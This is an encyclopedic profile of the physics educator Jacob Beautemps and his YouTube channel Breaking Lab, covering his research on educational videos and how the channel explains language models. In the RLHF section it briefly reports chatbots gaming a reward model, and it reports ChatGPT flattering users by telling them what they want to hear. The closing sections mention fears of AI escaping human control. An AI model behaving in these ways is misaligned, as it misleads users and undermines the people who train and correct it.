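# Jacob Beautemps and Breaking Lab on artificial intelligence and its dangers

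## Who Jacob Beautemps is and what Breaking Lab does

Jacob Beautemps (born 1993) is a German physics educator, author and science presenter. Since 2018 he has presented Breaking Lab, a German-language science channel on YouTube that he makes with the production company i&u TV. The channel had nearly 720,000 subscribers at the end of 2025. Its videos mainly explain how something works to viewers without training in the subject. It regularly covers energy, transport, sustainability and medicine, and artificial intelligence has come up since the channel's early days.

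His treatment of AI matters mainly because he reaches young people. Two German scientific societies have given him medals, and both mentioned this reach. Young Germans also use YouTube to study. *How to Make Educational Videos More Effective*, his doctoral thesis (Beautemps, 2024), cites a 2019 study by Jebe in which 86% of young people regularly watched videos there and 49% said they used it to learn for school. A Breaking Lab video may well be the first orderly account of ChatGPT that some of them come across, and it is in their own language and from someone they already trust on other topics, such as heat pumps.

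Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

### From teacher training to the camera

Beautemps grew up in Essen and studied physics and social sciences at the University of Cologne, planning to become a teacher. While studying, he worked part-time at i&u TV, the Cologne production company of the television host Günther Jauch, always behind the camera. In *It's wonderful to inspire others*, a 2025 interview with the Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians (GDNÄ), he said the company asked him to set up a YouTube channel, which he did, still off camera. When he was asked to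 present it, he

first said no, then agreed in his mid-twenties. According to Krauß (2024) in *There can be no science without freedom*, a profile for the portal deutschland.de, the channel's presenter had cancelled and someone had to step in to keep it going.

Beautemps at first hosted Breaking Lab with Philip Häusser, a physicist and computer scientist who had researched artificial intelligence for his doctorate. *Learning in front of the digital tube* (2019), a guide to science channels from the German inspection company TÜV Nord, names both as hosts. Beautemps was then still in teacher training. The pair took up questions such as whether AI could make people immortal, whether reading in the dark harms the eyes, and whether the infrasound from wind turbines is dangerous. Breaking Lab was therefore covering AI three years before ChatGPT came out, when one of its hosts had research training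 in the subject.

Beautemps trained in physics education rather than AI. He took a Master of Education and then a doctorate in physics education, both at Cologne, and passed his last oral examination in the autumn of 2024. His thesis examines what makes educational videos effective, and its subtitle refers to "AI-Driven Educational Videos" as a future development. *Dr Jacob Beautemps*, an undated profile from his speakers' agency, Premium Speakers, says his research at Cologne aims to develop an AI that analyses viewing behaviour and learning gains. The three studies in the thesis, however, relied on questionnaires, knowledge tests and eye tracking. On AI, he is best understood as a trained explainer who works from other people's research.

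By 2023 Beautemps also had some standing in German science journalism. Holtzbrinck Berlin's *Georg von Holtzbrinck Preis für Wissenschaftsjournalismus geht an Robert Gast, Magdalena Schmude* (2023) lists him on the jury of that science journalism prize, with the president of the German Research Foundation and the chair of the German Ethics Council. It also names him as scientific head of the Edu Media Lab at the University of Cologne. That same year he interviewed Bill Gates, together with polio survivors, about the international campaign against the disease.

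His first book, *Unsere Zukunft neu denken* ("Rethinking our future"), came out in early 2025 and became a bestseller in Germany. He talked to innovators in several countries for it, and its subjects include AI, energy, nutrition, climate change and medicine. Premium Speakers advertises the book as an optimistic view of the future. Also in 2025, Beautemps told the GDNÄ that many people in Germany were too pessimistic, and he announced a plan for a prize for German innovations. Viewers were to choose the winners, and the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) was to help find the candidates.

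He also runs an English-language channel, The German Science Guy, for an international audience. In October 2024, Krauß described it as covering the future of energy, mobility and the environment. Beautemps told her he runs it because science is international and progress depends on people in different countries working together.

### Television

Beautemps has worked for both of Germany's public broadcasting networks, ARD and ZDF, and for the private broadcaster RTL, in quite different roles.

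| Programme | Broadcaster | His role |
|---|---|---|
| *Science for Future* | SWR, a regional member of ARD | Presenter of his own documentary series, 2022 |
| *Tigerenten Club* (children's programme) | ARD and the children's channel KiKA | Regular guest as "Science Buddy" since 2021 |
| *1, 2 oder 3* (children's programme) | ZDF | Responsible for science topics; also on camera |
| *ZDF-Fernsehgarten* | ZDF | Guest |
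| *stern TV* | RTL | Responsible for science topics; later a guest |
| *5 gegen Jauch* | RTL | Guest |
| *Nachsitzen* | RTL | On camera |

Only *Science for Future* was his own format. Its three half-hour episodes, which SWR and ARD released in August 2022, covered carbon dioxide capture, the food of the future and new ways to recycle plastic waste. He is a regular guest on *Tigerenten Club*, not its presenter, according to a press release from the German Physical Society (DPG), *YouTube-Star und Wissensvermittler erhält Preis für herausragende Wissenschaftskommunikation* (2024).

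Sources differ slightly on what Beautemps did for *1, 2 oder 3* and *stern TV*. The Silbersalz Festival, a science and media festival, says he was responsible for the shows' scientific topics at the start of his career. An older profile from Premium Speakers lists both shows among his on-camera appearances. He may well have done both jobs, one after the other.

### How the channel works

Breaking Lab publishes two new videos a week and occasional livestreams. In 2025, a five-person editorial team helped Beautemps with research and production. He looks for topics that will matter in the future, and for topics that everybody discusses but hardly anybody examines in depth. He gave the GDNÄ the example of heat pumps, which Germans argued about at length even though, he said, most of them did not know how the technology worked. He explained it in a video of almost 20 minutes, which more than 1.2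 million people watched. People likewise used and argued about ChatGPT long before most of them had any idea how it worked.

The choice of topics also gives the channel a slant. Beautemps says he deals mostly with innovations and leaves nutrition and medicine more to other science YouTubers. The team often reports on start-ups, and he tells with evident pleasure how he went back to one and met people who had found their jobs there through his video. A channel of this kind will tend to present a new technology first as a possible solution to a problem, which is relevant to how it handles the dangers of AI.

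Breaking Lab is a commercial production. i&u TV belongs to LEONINE Studios, a German media company that produces films, series and social media content and is part of the Mediawan Group. Beautemps has also co-hosted Youtopia, a LEONINE live event about climate change and sustainability. He gives paid keynotes through his agency, two of them on AI. The evidence for his independence is mostly his own statements. He told the GDNÄ that he has complete freedom in designing the videos and that no one interferes, and he told Krauß that he had wanted to work on what interests his community, free from outside influence.

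Every statement on Breaking Lab has a source behind it, according to Premium Speakers. Beautemps says he openly cites studies and other reputable sources, as in a scientific paper. If he makes a mistake, he corrects it in one of the next videos. If someone turns hostile, which he says seldom happens, he refers them to the sources instead of arguing.

These descriptions come from Beautemps and the agency that markets him, so they show what the team intends, not how often it succeeds. The rule does let a doubtful viewer trace a claim back to its source. However, in the survey of more than 5,000 viewers of science videos that opens his thesis, Beautemps found that people valued credible sources highly but checked them much less often. Most of the audience therefore seems to take the sources on trust, and the accuracy of the videos depends heavily on how well the team of five has read those sources.

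The rule is easier to apply to some questions about AI than to others. A presenter can cite published research for each step of how a large language model predicts text. Claims about whether superintelligence will arrive, and whether people would then lose control of it, are forecasts. A citation can show that a particular researcher expects a catastrophe, or expects none, but not that the researcher is right.

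### The audience

Breaking Lab passed 100,000 subscribers in December 2019 and 500,000 in June 2022. The DPG counted over 600,000 followers in June 2024, and the channel had nearly 720,000 at the end of 2025. The agency's undated profile lists over 724,000.

The channel's subscriber growth slowed from roughly 13,000 a month between December 2019 and June 2022 to roughly 5,000 a month from then until the end of 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so everything Breaking Lab has made about it falls in the slower period, and the totals show no sign that AI brought a surge of new subscribers. Monthly views have held up better. The podcast directory Chartable lists over three million a month in its entry for an April 2022 interview with Beautemps, and by late 2025 he put the average at 4.5 million.

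These numbers are middling by international standards. In *Germany's leading science influencers*, Krauß (2025) gives 24.1 million subscribers for Kurzgesagt, an animation channel from Munich, and 1.7 million for the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, but both publish in English. Breaking Lab is one of the largest German-language science channels. Beautemps does not regard the others as rivals. He says people who watch a video by the chemist Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim often watch one of his afterwards, and vice versa.

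### The two medals

The German Physical Society (DPG) announced in June 2024 that Beautemps would receive its medal for science journalism that November in Bad Honnef. The society has awarded the medal since 1985 to people whose journalism spreads scientific and physical thinking in society, according to DPG's *Medal for scientific journalism*. Earlier winners include the astrophysicist and television host Harald Lesch and the children's programme *Sendung mit der Maus*. The DPG cited Beautemps's presentation of current and socially relevant topics in physics, especially to a young audience. Its president, Klaus Richter, praised him for carrying enthusiasm for physics into the digital world. Beautemps had been a member since 2021.

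On 3 December 2025 the GDNÄ gave Beautemps its Lorenz Oken Medal, named after the naturalist who founded the society in 1822. The selection committee chose him because he communicates complex topics "in an understandable and innovative way" and so reaches young people in particular, according to GDNÄ's *Award for outstanding science communication*. Two of the society's youngest members, a first-semester medical student and a school leaver who planned to study physics, gave the speeches in his honour.

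Neither society mentioned AI in its reasons for the award. Both medals recognise how he explains science and the age of his audience, so they are not evidence that experts have judged his AI videos. The GDNÄ presented its medal, the second of the two, at the Science Communication Forum in Stuttgart, whose theme that year was "Algorithms, platforms and AI". Beautemps had announced a keynote on learning, which he considers the most important skill of the 21st century. According to GDNÄ's *Lorenz-Oken-Medaille für Jacob Beautemps*, he used it to give the audience rules for social media, including good visuals, a clear structure and attention to viewers' actual questions.

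## How Breaking Lab explains ChatGPT and language models

Breaking Lab's German-language video on how ChatGPT works was online by 3 May 2023, about five months after the chatbot came out. That day, Schenk (2023) recommended it in *ChatGPT*, an article in the online magazine of the German insurer ERGO, along with an English-language video by the science YouTuber Arvin Ash. Schenk wrote that both videos had helped the magazine's own staff.

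Schenk quotes the Breaking Lab team's description of its video. The team complains that people mostly come across ChatGPT in tips for making money, warnings and funny hacks, while the technology itself gets too little attention. It promises to explain as clearly as possible how everything works and how big a revolution ChatGPT is, as well as what AI can "NOT yet do" and what it "may never be able to do".

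Only this description is documented, not the explanation that follows it. Schenk doesn't give the video's title or upload date, or name any of the limits it describes, so they can't be compared with what AI can do in 2026. The article's subheading, "Algorithms, vectors and probabilities", suggests that the video covers these topics, but it refers to both videos. The recommendation comes from someone who wanted the technology explained, not from a specialist who checked the explanation.

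"Not yet" and "may never" are very different claims. Anyone can check the first by trying a newer chatbot a year later. The second needs a reason why the technology could never succeed, and people often argue that a language model only predicts the next word. The strength of that argument depends on what the prediction involves.

### From text to the next word

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training, using a program that starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Common words therefore become one token and rarer words several. Hildebrandt (2023) gives the size of the list as 50,257 tokens in *Textgenerierende KI in der Hochschulbildung*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Mainz. German compounds such as *Wärmepumpe* (heat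 pump) usually split into more pieces than English words because the early lists came mostly from English text.

The program then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Hildebrandt says ChatGPT uses 12,288 numbers per token. Both of his figures match GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends. In GPT-3, the table of vectors alone holds about 618 million numbers, and newer models use longer lists of tokens.

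Hildebrandt uses sentences with gaps, such as "the _ cat", to explain where these numbers come from. A program works out from a large collection of texts how probable each word is in the gap, and words that often fit the same gaps get similar vectors. In GPT models, the numbers are set during the same training as the rest of the network, but the effect is much the same, with words that have similar uses lying close together.

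So far each token has the same vector in every sentence, even when its meaning changes. The German word *Bank*, for example, can mean a bench or a financial institution. To account for context, the network passes the vectors through many layers (96 in GPT-3). In each layer, a step called attention calculates how much every earlier token matters for the current one and mixes their vectors in those proportions. If the text has already mentioned interest rates, the vector for *Bank* shifts towards the financial meaning.

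After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the end of the text to give every token on the list a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum runs over all tokens on the list. Raising $e$ to each score makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

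Suppose, in an example that is not from the video, that the text so far is "A heat pump warms the" and only three words can follow: "house" with a score of 3, "water" with 1 and "moon" with 0. Raising $e$ to each score gives about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 23.80. Dividing each by this total gives about 84%, 11% and 4%, which add up to 99% because of rounding.

The program usually draws a word at random according to the probabilities instead of just taking the top one, so "water" would come up about one time in nine. This is one reason the same question can get different answers. Developers can control how much the draw varies by changing a setting called temperature, a number that divides all the scores before they go into the formula.

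| Next word | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 3 | 84% | 98% | 63% |
| water | 1 | 11% | 2% | 23% |
| moon | 0 | 4% | 0.2% | 14% |

When completing a sentence about what a heat pump warms, the program almost always picks "house" at a low temperature, but at a high one it picks "moon" one time in seven. It adds each token it draws to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

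Training makes the network's scores more accurate. PBS's *How large language models like ChatGPT work* describes how models take in books, articles and websites from the internet and pick up patterns from billions of words. At each point in these texts, the training program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the heat pump example, it is 0.17 if the real text continued with "house" and 2.17 if it continued with "water". The program then adjusts the network's numbers very slightly to make the real token more probable.

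The fact that a language model is trained "only" to predict words does not prove that a task is beyond it. One speaker in the PBS film holds that anything good at predicting the next word must understand something about the sentence, such as its style and feeling. Whether or not "understand" is the right word, the argument is basically sound, because a model can't reliably predict the last line of a long calculation without doing something equivalent to the calculation.

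It does explain a typical weakness of language models, though. A high probability means that a word fits the text, not that the resulting sentence is true. If the training texts rarely mention a person's year of birth, several wrong years may fit as well as the right one, and the program will still pick one.

### From text predictor to chatbot

A model with only this training makes a poor chatbot. Given the question "How does a heat pump work?", it may well continue with more questions, because questions often appear in lists, such as in exam papers. Developers have to train it further before it reliably answers questions.

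In *So How Does ChatGPT really work*, Ash says that ChatGPT uses supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Both belong to this second phase. He also says that the "P" in GPT, for "pre-trained", means that humans pre-trained the model. This is misleading, because pre-training uses ordinary text and hardly any human judgement. People's ratings are used afterwards.

The further training starts with people who write good answers to sample questions. The model trains on these answers token by token, as before. It then produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them. They cannot rank millions of answers, so developers train a second network to predict their preferences. This network, the reward model, gives each answer a number $r$. The numbers have to fit the rankings according to a formula:

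$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A has a lead of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer it. With a lead of 3, the chance is 95%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the chatbot. Without it, the chatbot tends to learn to write strange texts that score well but that no person would like.

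The finished chatbot still draws one token after another, but the probabilities now depend partly on which answers the raters liked, and people do not only like correct answers. Selbsthilfe RLP's *Das Wichtigste zu ChatGPT auf einen Blick*, a German checklist, warns that ChatGPT often tells people what they want to hear, which can lead them to stop questioning their own views. The checklist mentions human feedback as a separate point, but the two are connected because training makes agreement more probable if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

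Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The reward depends on whether the result is correct, not on whether a person likes it. Explanations of ChatGPT published in spring 2023 don't cover this development.

Beautemps wrote about the technology in the outlook of his thesis, more than a year after the video. He adopts IBM's definition of generative AI as deep-learning models that produce text, images and other content based on their training data. He traces the technology to a 2014 paper by the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues on generative adversarial networks. In these systems, one network produces data such as images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. They were a milestone for generated images, but ChatGPT comes from a different line of research, and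 Beautemps does not mention next-word prediction. The passage is therefore wrong as a history of chatbots. However, it is only a short part of a thesis about educational videos, and it is weak evidence of how well the video explained ChatGPT.

### What viewers value and what they learn

Schenk found the video helpful, but nobody has published a test of what its viewers learned. This matters because, in Beautemps's own research, what viewers said they valued did not reliably match what helped them learn.

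His first study, with his doctoral supervisor André Bresges, was an online survey in October and November 2019. Its 48 questions drew on conversations with professional YouTubers and on a post that asked the Breaking Lab community what makes a good educational video. Breaking Lab and four other German science channels invited their viewers to take part. The survey drew 5,158 participants, of whom 3,881 completed the questionnaire. Their median age was 18 and 88% were male.

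Respondents valued structure most. More than 85% found it important for a video to name its topic at the beginning, almost 80% wanted a conclusion, and about 70% wanted important information repeated. Sound mattered more to them than picture quality. In a ranking of visual elements, 40% put real footage of the topic first and 24% put animations first. Beautemps and Bresges used such answers to compile a checklist of 17 rules for video makers.

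Some of the survey answers are hard to reconcile. Just over 70% valued sources, but 35% checked them. About half sometimes watched a video just because they liked the presenter, yet 39% ranked pictures of the presenter last among the visual elements. Most wanted videos of 7 to 15 minutes. Beautemps gives their share as 68% in his thesis, but the survey's figures, 47% for 7 to 10 minutes and 37% for 11 to 15, add up to 84%. His popular heat pump video is longer than most respondents said they wanted.

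The survey shows what young, mostly male science fans think of science videos, which is useful to a channel with that audience. Beautemps needed a test to find out whether any of the 17 rules helps people learn, because the survey cannot show that.

Beautemps and Bresges (2022), in *The influence of the parasocial relationship on the learning motivation and learning growth*, studied 2,643 people, again recruited through science and technology channels. They answered seven questions on Newton's laws of motion, watched a video of about four and a half minutes that Beautemps had made and presented, and answered the same questions again. The video began with passers-by predicting whether a heavy or a light ball would hit the ground first, because earlier research had found that videos teach better if they address common mistakes.

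The average score rose from 3.8 to 4.7 out of 7. Beautemps and Bresges report an effect size of 0.65, meaning that the average gain was 0.65 times the spread (standard deviation) of the gains. In his thesis, Beautemps gives a formula that divides by the spread of the first test's scores instead, which gives an effect size of about 0.44. No comparison group took the test twice without the video, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions a second time. On the other hand, 11% had full marks on the first test and could not improve.

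The study was mainly about parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that viewers form with people they know only from the screen. Participants rated 20 statements about the presenter, such as that they felt as comfortable with him as with friends. The strength of the bond was almost unrelated to how much they learned (a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). It was weakly related to their interest in the topic (0.19), accounting for only about 3.5% of the differences in interest. This second correlation was somewhat stronger among women (0.25), but only about 250 women took part.

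Even this weak connection could run either way, because people who like physics may warm more easily to someone who explains it. Beautemps nevertheless concludes in his thesis that such bonds raise motivation and so make deeper learning easier. That may be true over months of watching the same channel, but a study of a single short video could not show it, and he and Bresges call for longer studies.

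In the third study, from 2024, Beautemps, Bresges and the physics education researcher Sebastian Becker-Genschow examined whether the presenter should be in the picture. They showed 32 prospective physics teachers an animation about why there are seasons, using two versions with identical sound, only one of which had a presenter standing in the animation. The participants took a knowledge test before and after. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at the areas that mattered for the explanation, such as the angle at which sunlight meets the Earth.

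Both groups learned something, but the group without the presenter learned more and looked longer at the important areas. Beautemps explains this with cognitive load, because people can take in only so much at once and a person in the picture draws attention away from the content. When the presenter pointed at something with his hands, however, viewers looked at the important areas longer with him than without him. Beautemps's summary in the thesis gives no effect sizes, and the 32 future physics teachers were a small and unusual audience.

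If the result holds more widely, it matters particularly for videos about language models. Tokens and vectors can't be filmed, so a presenter has to rely on animation, and he would do best to appear in it only when he is pointing at something. Viewers might still miss him, since his face may be why they clicked on the video, even if it doesn't help them follow the softmax formula.

### AI that makes or assesses videos

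Beautemps also wants to use AI to improve educational videos. According to Premium Speakers, he aims to develop an AI at Cologne that would help create a catalogue of what makes a good educational video. The 17 rules are already such a catalogue, but they come from the survey, not from an AI. The agency's undated profile still describes him as writing his thesis, so the plan may be several years old. His thesis reports no working system.

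An AI that finds patterns in viewing behaviour would be a sensible next step from Beautemps's studies. The test with 2,643 people measured learning but not how they watched, for example where they paused or skipped. The eye-tracking study measured both, but with only 32 people. The AI would need both kinds of data from a large number of viewers, and collecting them is probably harder than building it.

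The thesis outlook discusses a different use of AI, producing the videos themselves. Beautemps suggests giving an AI the research on structure and wording so that it can use it to revise scripts. He also expects videos tailored to particular groups. His most ambitious idea addresses the main weakness of video, that it cannot respond to the viewer. A teacher can build in a quiz, but would have to film a separate continuation for every possible answer. A language model could instead interpret the viewer's answer, and generative AI could produce a suitable continuation. Chatbots can already question learners and respond to them in text, but he points out that people learn more efficiently when they both see and hear information.

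The evidence he cites covers much simpler uses. A 2023 study by Leiker and colleagues found no difference in learning between a real presenter and an AI-generated one. In a 2024 study by Chen and Wu, learning poems was less mentally demanding with AI-generated videos than with text and pictures in books. Neither study tested a video that responds to the learner. Beautemps asks whether it matters to people in the long run that their teacher is real. His own results suggest that viewers of a single short video would learn nearly as much from an artificial presenter, but might lose some interest in the topic.

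## What he says about AI's risks, creativity, learning, work and media

Disinformation is the only danger of AI on which Beautemps has a documented view. In October 2024, while talking to Krauß about academic freedom, he described the fight against misinformation as one of the greatest current challenges. Krauß adds that the risk is growing because social media spread information so fast and because people use AI more, but this is in her words and may be partly her own view. His remedy is media literacy. She quotes him as saying that society has to learn to use its media "without falling for fake news all the time". He cites no figures or studies.

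He has no documented statements on superintelligence, loss of control, AI regulation or AI's effect on jobs, and none that give a probability or date for any danger. He publishes two videos a week and may well have discussed all of these on camera, so the lack of documented statements doesn't show that he thinks the dangers are small. Outside opinions of his AI videos are also scarce, and Schenk's 2023 recommendation is the only dated one from a named person.

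### Fake news and trust

Events since the interview support the point about disinformation. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, fact-checkers at the broadcaster BR24 identified hundreds of AI-generated news videos on TikTok about invented German government measures. The videos show pictures of Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in May 2025. The measures would affect ordinary people and are tied to real political debates, which makes them more believable. Some videos reached millions of viewers.

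It is less clear that media literacy can deal with this. Such videos often sound plausible, so viewers would have to check the source. In Beautemps's own survey, only about a third of viewers did that, even though they were science fans. His advice to explain why a common misconception is wrong may help more. He told the GDNÄ that this works very well, and that people in experiments learned hardly anything from material that left it out. But a fake may already have had millions of views by the time someone makes a video correcting it.

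His research also suggests a risk he does not discuss. Beautemps writes in his thesis that the one-sided bond between viewers and a presenter is useful in educational videos because it helps viewers accept the content. If so, the bond should also help them accept false content, whether from a real presenter who is wrong or from an AI-generated copy of one they trust.

He calls trust the "be-all and end-all" of good communication and advises presenters to earn it by introducing themselves, explaining their expertise and showing where their information comes from. A fake presenter can easily do the first two, but showing sources protects viewers better because they can look up a source without relying on the presenter.

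### Learning with AI

Beautemps was interested in AI as a tool for learning well before ChatGPT. c/o pop's *Breaking Lab*, a festival profile probably from 2019 or 2020 (it gives his age as 26), says he was researching how AI could improve learning on YouTube. His talks on AI came later. When his channel had about 252,000 subscribers, Premium Speakers offered five talks by him, none about AI. One argued for watching more YouTube at school. That talk is no longer listed, and the newer list includes one on the "irreplaceable role of human learning in the age of AI".

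Beautemps states his hopes for AI most clearly at the end of his thesis. He expects generative AI to make educational videos increasingly easy to produce. He thinks that in the long term, videos that respond to the learner could be combined with virtual reality and significantly improve digital learning for many people. He also mentions "imminent challenges of AI", without saying what they are, and sees "a glimmer of hope" that the technology will make digital education better and open it to more people. His agency and publisher advertise him in much less guarded terms.

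Part of his evidence is how good generated video had already become. He writes that AI could make consistent videos several minutes long, and cites OpenAI's report on its video generator Sora. He was right that generated video was improving, but the report gave a maximum length of about one minute, so he somewhat overstated what the technology could do.

Not every successful science YouTuber has gone the way he expects. In *Epic Spaceman Uses Animation, VFX To Explain Science. Without AI*, Lang (2026) interviewed Toby Lockerbie, who taught himself animation and visual effects and built one of YouTube's top science channels. Lockerbie says generative AI has no place in his videos. His success shows that a channel could still do very well without it in 2026, but it doesn't refute the forecast, since AI can still make production easier for everyone else.

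A more serious problem is that AI can make videos easier to produce without making them better at teaching. Beautemps tested presenters inside animations partly because AI-supported effects in apps such as TikTok and Instagram had made the combination so easy that it was becoming common. In his small study, viewers who saw no presenter learned more. If that result is right, AI had helped spread a format that hinders learning.

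He also concedes that researchers still have significant gaps in their knowledge of what makes a good educational video. An AI that applied today's rules to every script would repeat the mistakes in those rules in every video. He answers that this makes the research more urgent, because AI will let video makers apply the findings directly. That reply is reasonable only if the research is done before the videos are mass-produced.

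### What might be irreplaceable

Beautemps has not published the argument of his talk on human learning. The title may mean that people still need to learn things for themselves when a machine can answer their questions. His remarks on fake news offer one reason to think so, since someone who knows nothing about a subject is less likely to notice when an answer about it is false. The title may instead mean that people need to learn from other people, and his research is more relevant to this reading.

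In his thesis he lists six things that earlier studies found to strengthen the bond with a presenter:

- how likeable the presenter is
- how far the presenter shares the viewer's values and opinions
- how authentic the presenter and the setting seem
- how much time the viewer spends with the presenter
- whether the viewer can interact with the presenter's content
- how much the viewer knows about the presenter

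The list does not clearly favour a human presenter over an artificial one. An artificial presenter should do badly on authenticity once viewers know what it is, and it has no life for them to get to know. But it could do very well on interaction. Beautemps cites a study in which a single exchange in the comments strengthened the bond, and a chatbot can reply to everyone, which a human with hundreds of thousands of subscribers can't do.

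The main objection to the idea that human teachers are irreplaceable is his own finding that the strength of the bond had almost nothing to do with how much people learned. He did not expect this and suggests several explanations. His participants were 24 on average, older than those in earlier studies, and other researchers had measured the bond differently. Many participants also knew the physics already, which left them little room to improve. These are fair explanations of how he could have missed an effect, but they are not evidence that one exists.

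His argument about motivation is stronger. He told the GDNÄ that the person in front of the camera is an important reason why people take up a topic at all, and that trust grows over time. A human presenter may therefore matter most before the lesson begins, when someone decides whether to watch a video about physics or something else.

### Creativity and work

The publisher advertises Beautemps's book, whose English title is *Rethinking Our Future* (Beautemps, 2025), with questions including "Will artificial intelligence really make us more creative?" His agency offers a talk on the same question. Neither gives his answer, and the word "really" is not enough to infer one.

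Beautemps told Krauß that many great inventions were not developed deliberately but came out of "flexible creative processes". He was arguing for researchers' freedom from political and business interests, not talking about AI. But if he is right about inventions, it matters more whether people who use AI come across more things they weren't looking for than whether they finish planned tasks sooner, and AI could easily help only with the planned tasks.

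He comes closest to discussing work when he asks in his thesis whether it matters to learners that their teacher is a real person. The question concerns his own occupation, but he treats it as one about learning, not employment. He proposes an AI that generates videos in response to a learner's answers, which would mostly be new work because hardly any teacher has the means to film them. He also proposes using AI to revise scripts, which people on editorial teams like his already do.

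He also told the GDNÄ that YouTubers, unlike people in television, don't have to fight for airtime and can promote each other instead. He is right about airtime, since YouTube has no schedule to fill, but viewers' time is still limited. If AI makes science videos very cheap to produce, human presenters may have to compete for that time with far more rivals, many of whom will have no interest in promoting anyone else.

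### Optimism and where it comes from

The publisher advertises the book as featuring innovations "that make you look forward to tomorrow". For it, Beautemps interviewed Bill Gates as well as a vice president of Google and the head of the federal innovation agency SPRIND, among others.

People who develop a technology usually know best how it works and what is slowing its progress. They are also likely to believe in it, and they often make money from it. Google sells AI, and so does Microsoft, which Gates co-founded. A book based on interviews with successful innovators also tends to leave out people whose ideas failed and people harmed by ideas that succeeded. The interviewees may still be right, but a reader would want to hear from someone with no stake in the outcome before accepting their view of AI.

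SPRIND is a more complicated case because it sells nothing. But its head is a source for the book, the agency has had Beautemps as a guest on its podcast, and it agreed to help find candidates for his planned innovation prize, which he was also asking companies to support. The categories he named for the prize were medicine, energy and mobility, not AI. None of this is improper, but it means he works closely with people whose job is to promote innovation.

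Worry about AI can also be profitable. *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024), a video of almost 17 minutes by the Munich animation channel Kurzgesagt, is about an invention that may end humanity's unrivalled position on Earth. In the video's description, the channel asks viewers whether they are scared of an AI takeover and offers them a "Survival Kit" from its shop. A commercial motive is therefore a reason to check an optimist's claims, but not to trust a pessimist's more.

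There is a good case for hopeful science communication. Beautemps thinks many Germans are too pessimistic, and he says some viewers wrote that he had interested them in renewable energy and they were now studying it. A few grateful comments are only anecdotal evidence, but it is easy to believe that people choose a field because someone made it look worth entering. Hopeful science communication also clearly has an audience. Patton (2026), in *Why Science and Education Videos Are Thriving on YouTube*, counts "optimistic experiments" among the science videos that are finding viewers outside the classroom.

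The case is weaker for AI than for heat pumps. Enthusiasm for new technology mostly helps with climate change, because the technology is a large part of the solution, but it may just speed up the more serious dangers of AI, which come from the technology itself. Hope would still be useful if it led people to work on making AI safe, much as some of his viewers went off to study renewable energy, but they would first have to hear what the dangers are.

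### In the German-language debate

The German-language debate about advanced AI has largely been about how far the technology will go and whether people will be able to control it. Beautemps has no documented view on either question. In spring 2025 the non-profit AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In a sceptical comic essay, *AI 2027 dieser Comic ordnet die angebliche KI Apokalypse ein*, Schneider writes that almost all German media covered it, from *Der Spiegel* to a Protestant Sunday paper. She doubts that the only choice is between the rule of American and Chinese tech oligarchs and subjugation by a machine. That August, the Science Media Center held a press briefing, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), on whether language models lead to general AI. One expert said that even the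 people who train these systems usually don't know exactly what the models can and cannot do, which is a good reason for caution about the Breaking Lab team's 2023 promise to explain what AI "may never be able to do". In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that if people build systems more powerful than themselves without being able to control them, they will have as little say over their own existence as chimpanzees now have against humans. He wants companies to prove that such systems are safe before they build them, though he admits that "safe" is hard to define. Beautemps's documented remarks are about more immediate, everyday matters, such as fake news and how people learn. They are closest to the Science Media Center's work, which also aims to help people judge claims about AI for themselves.
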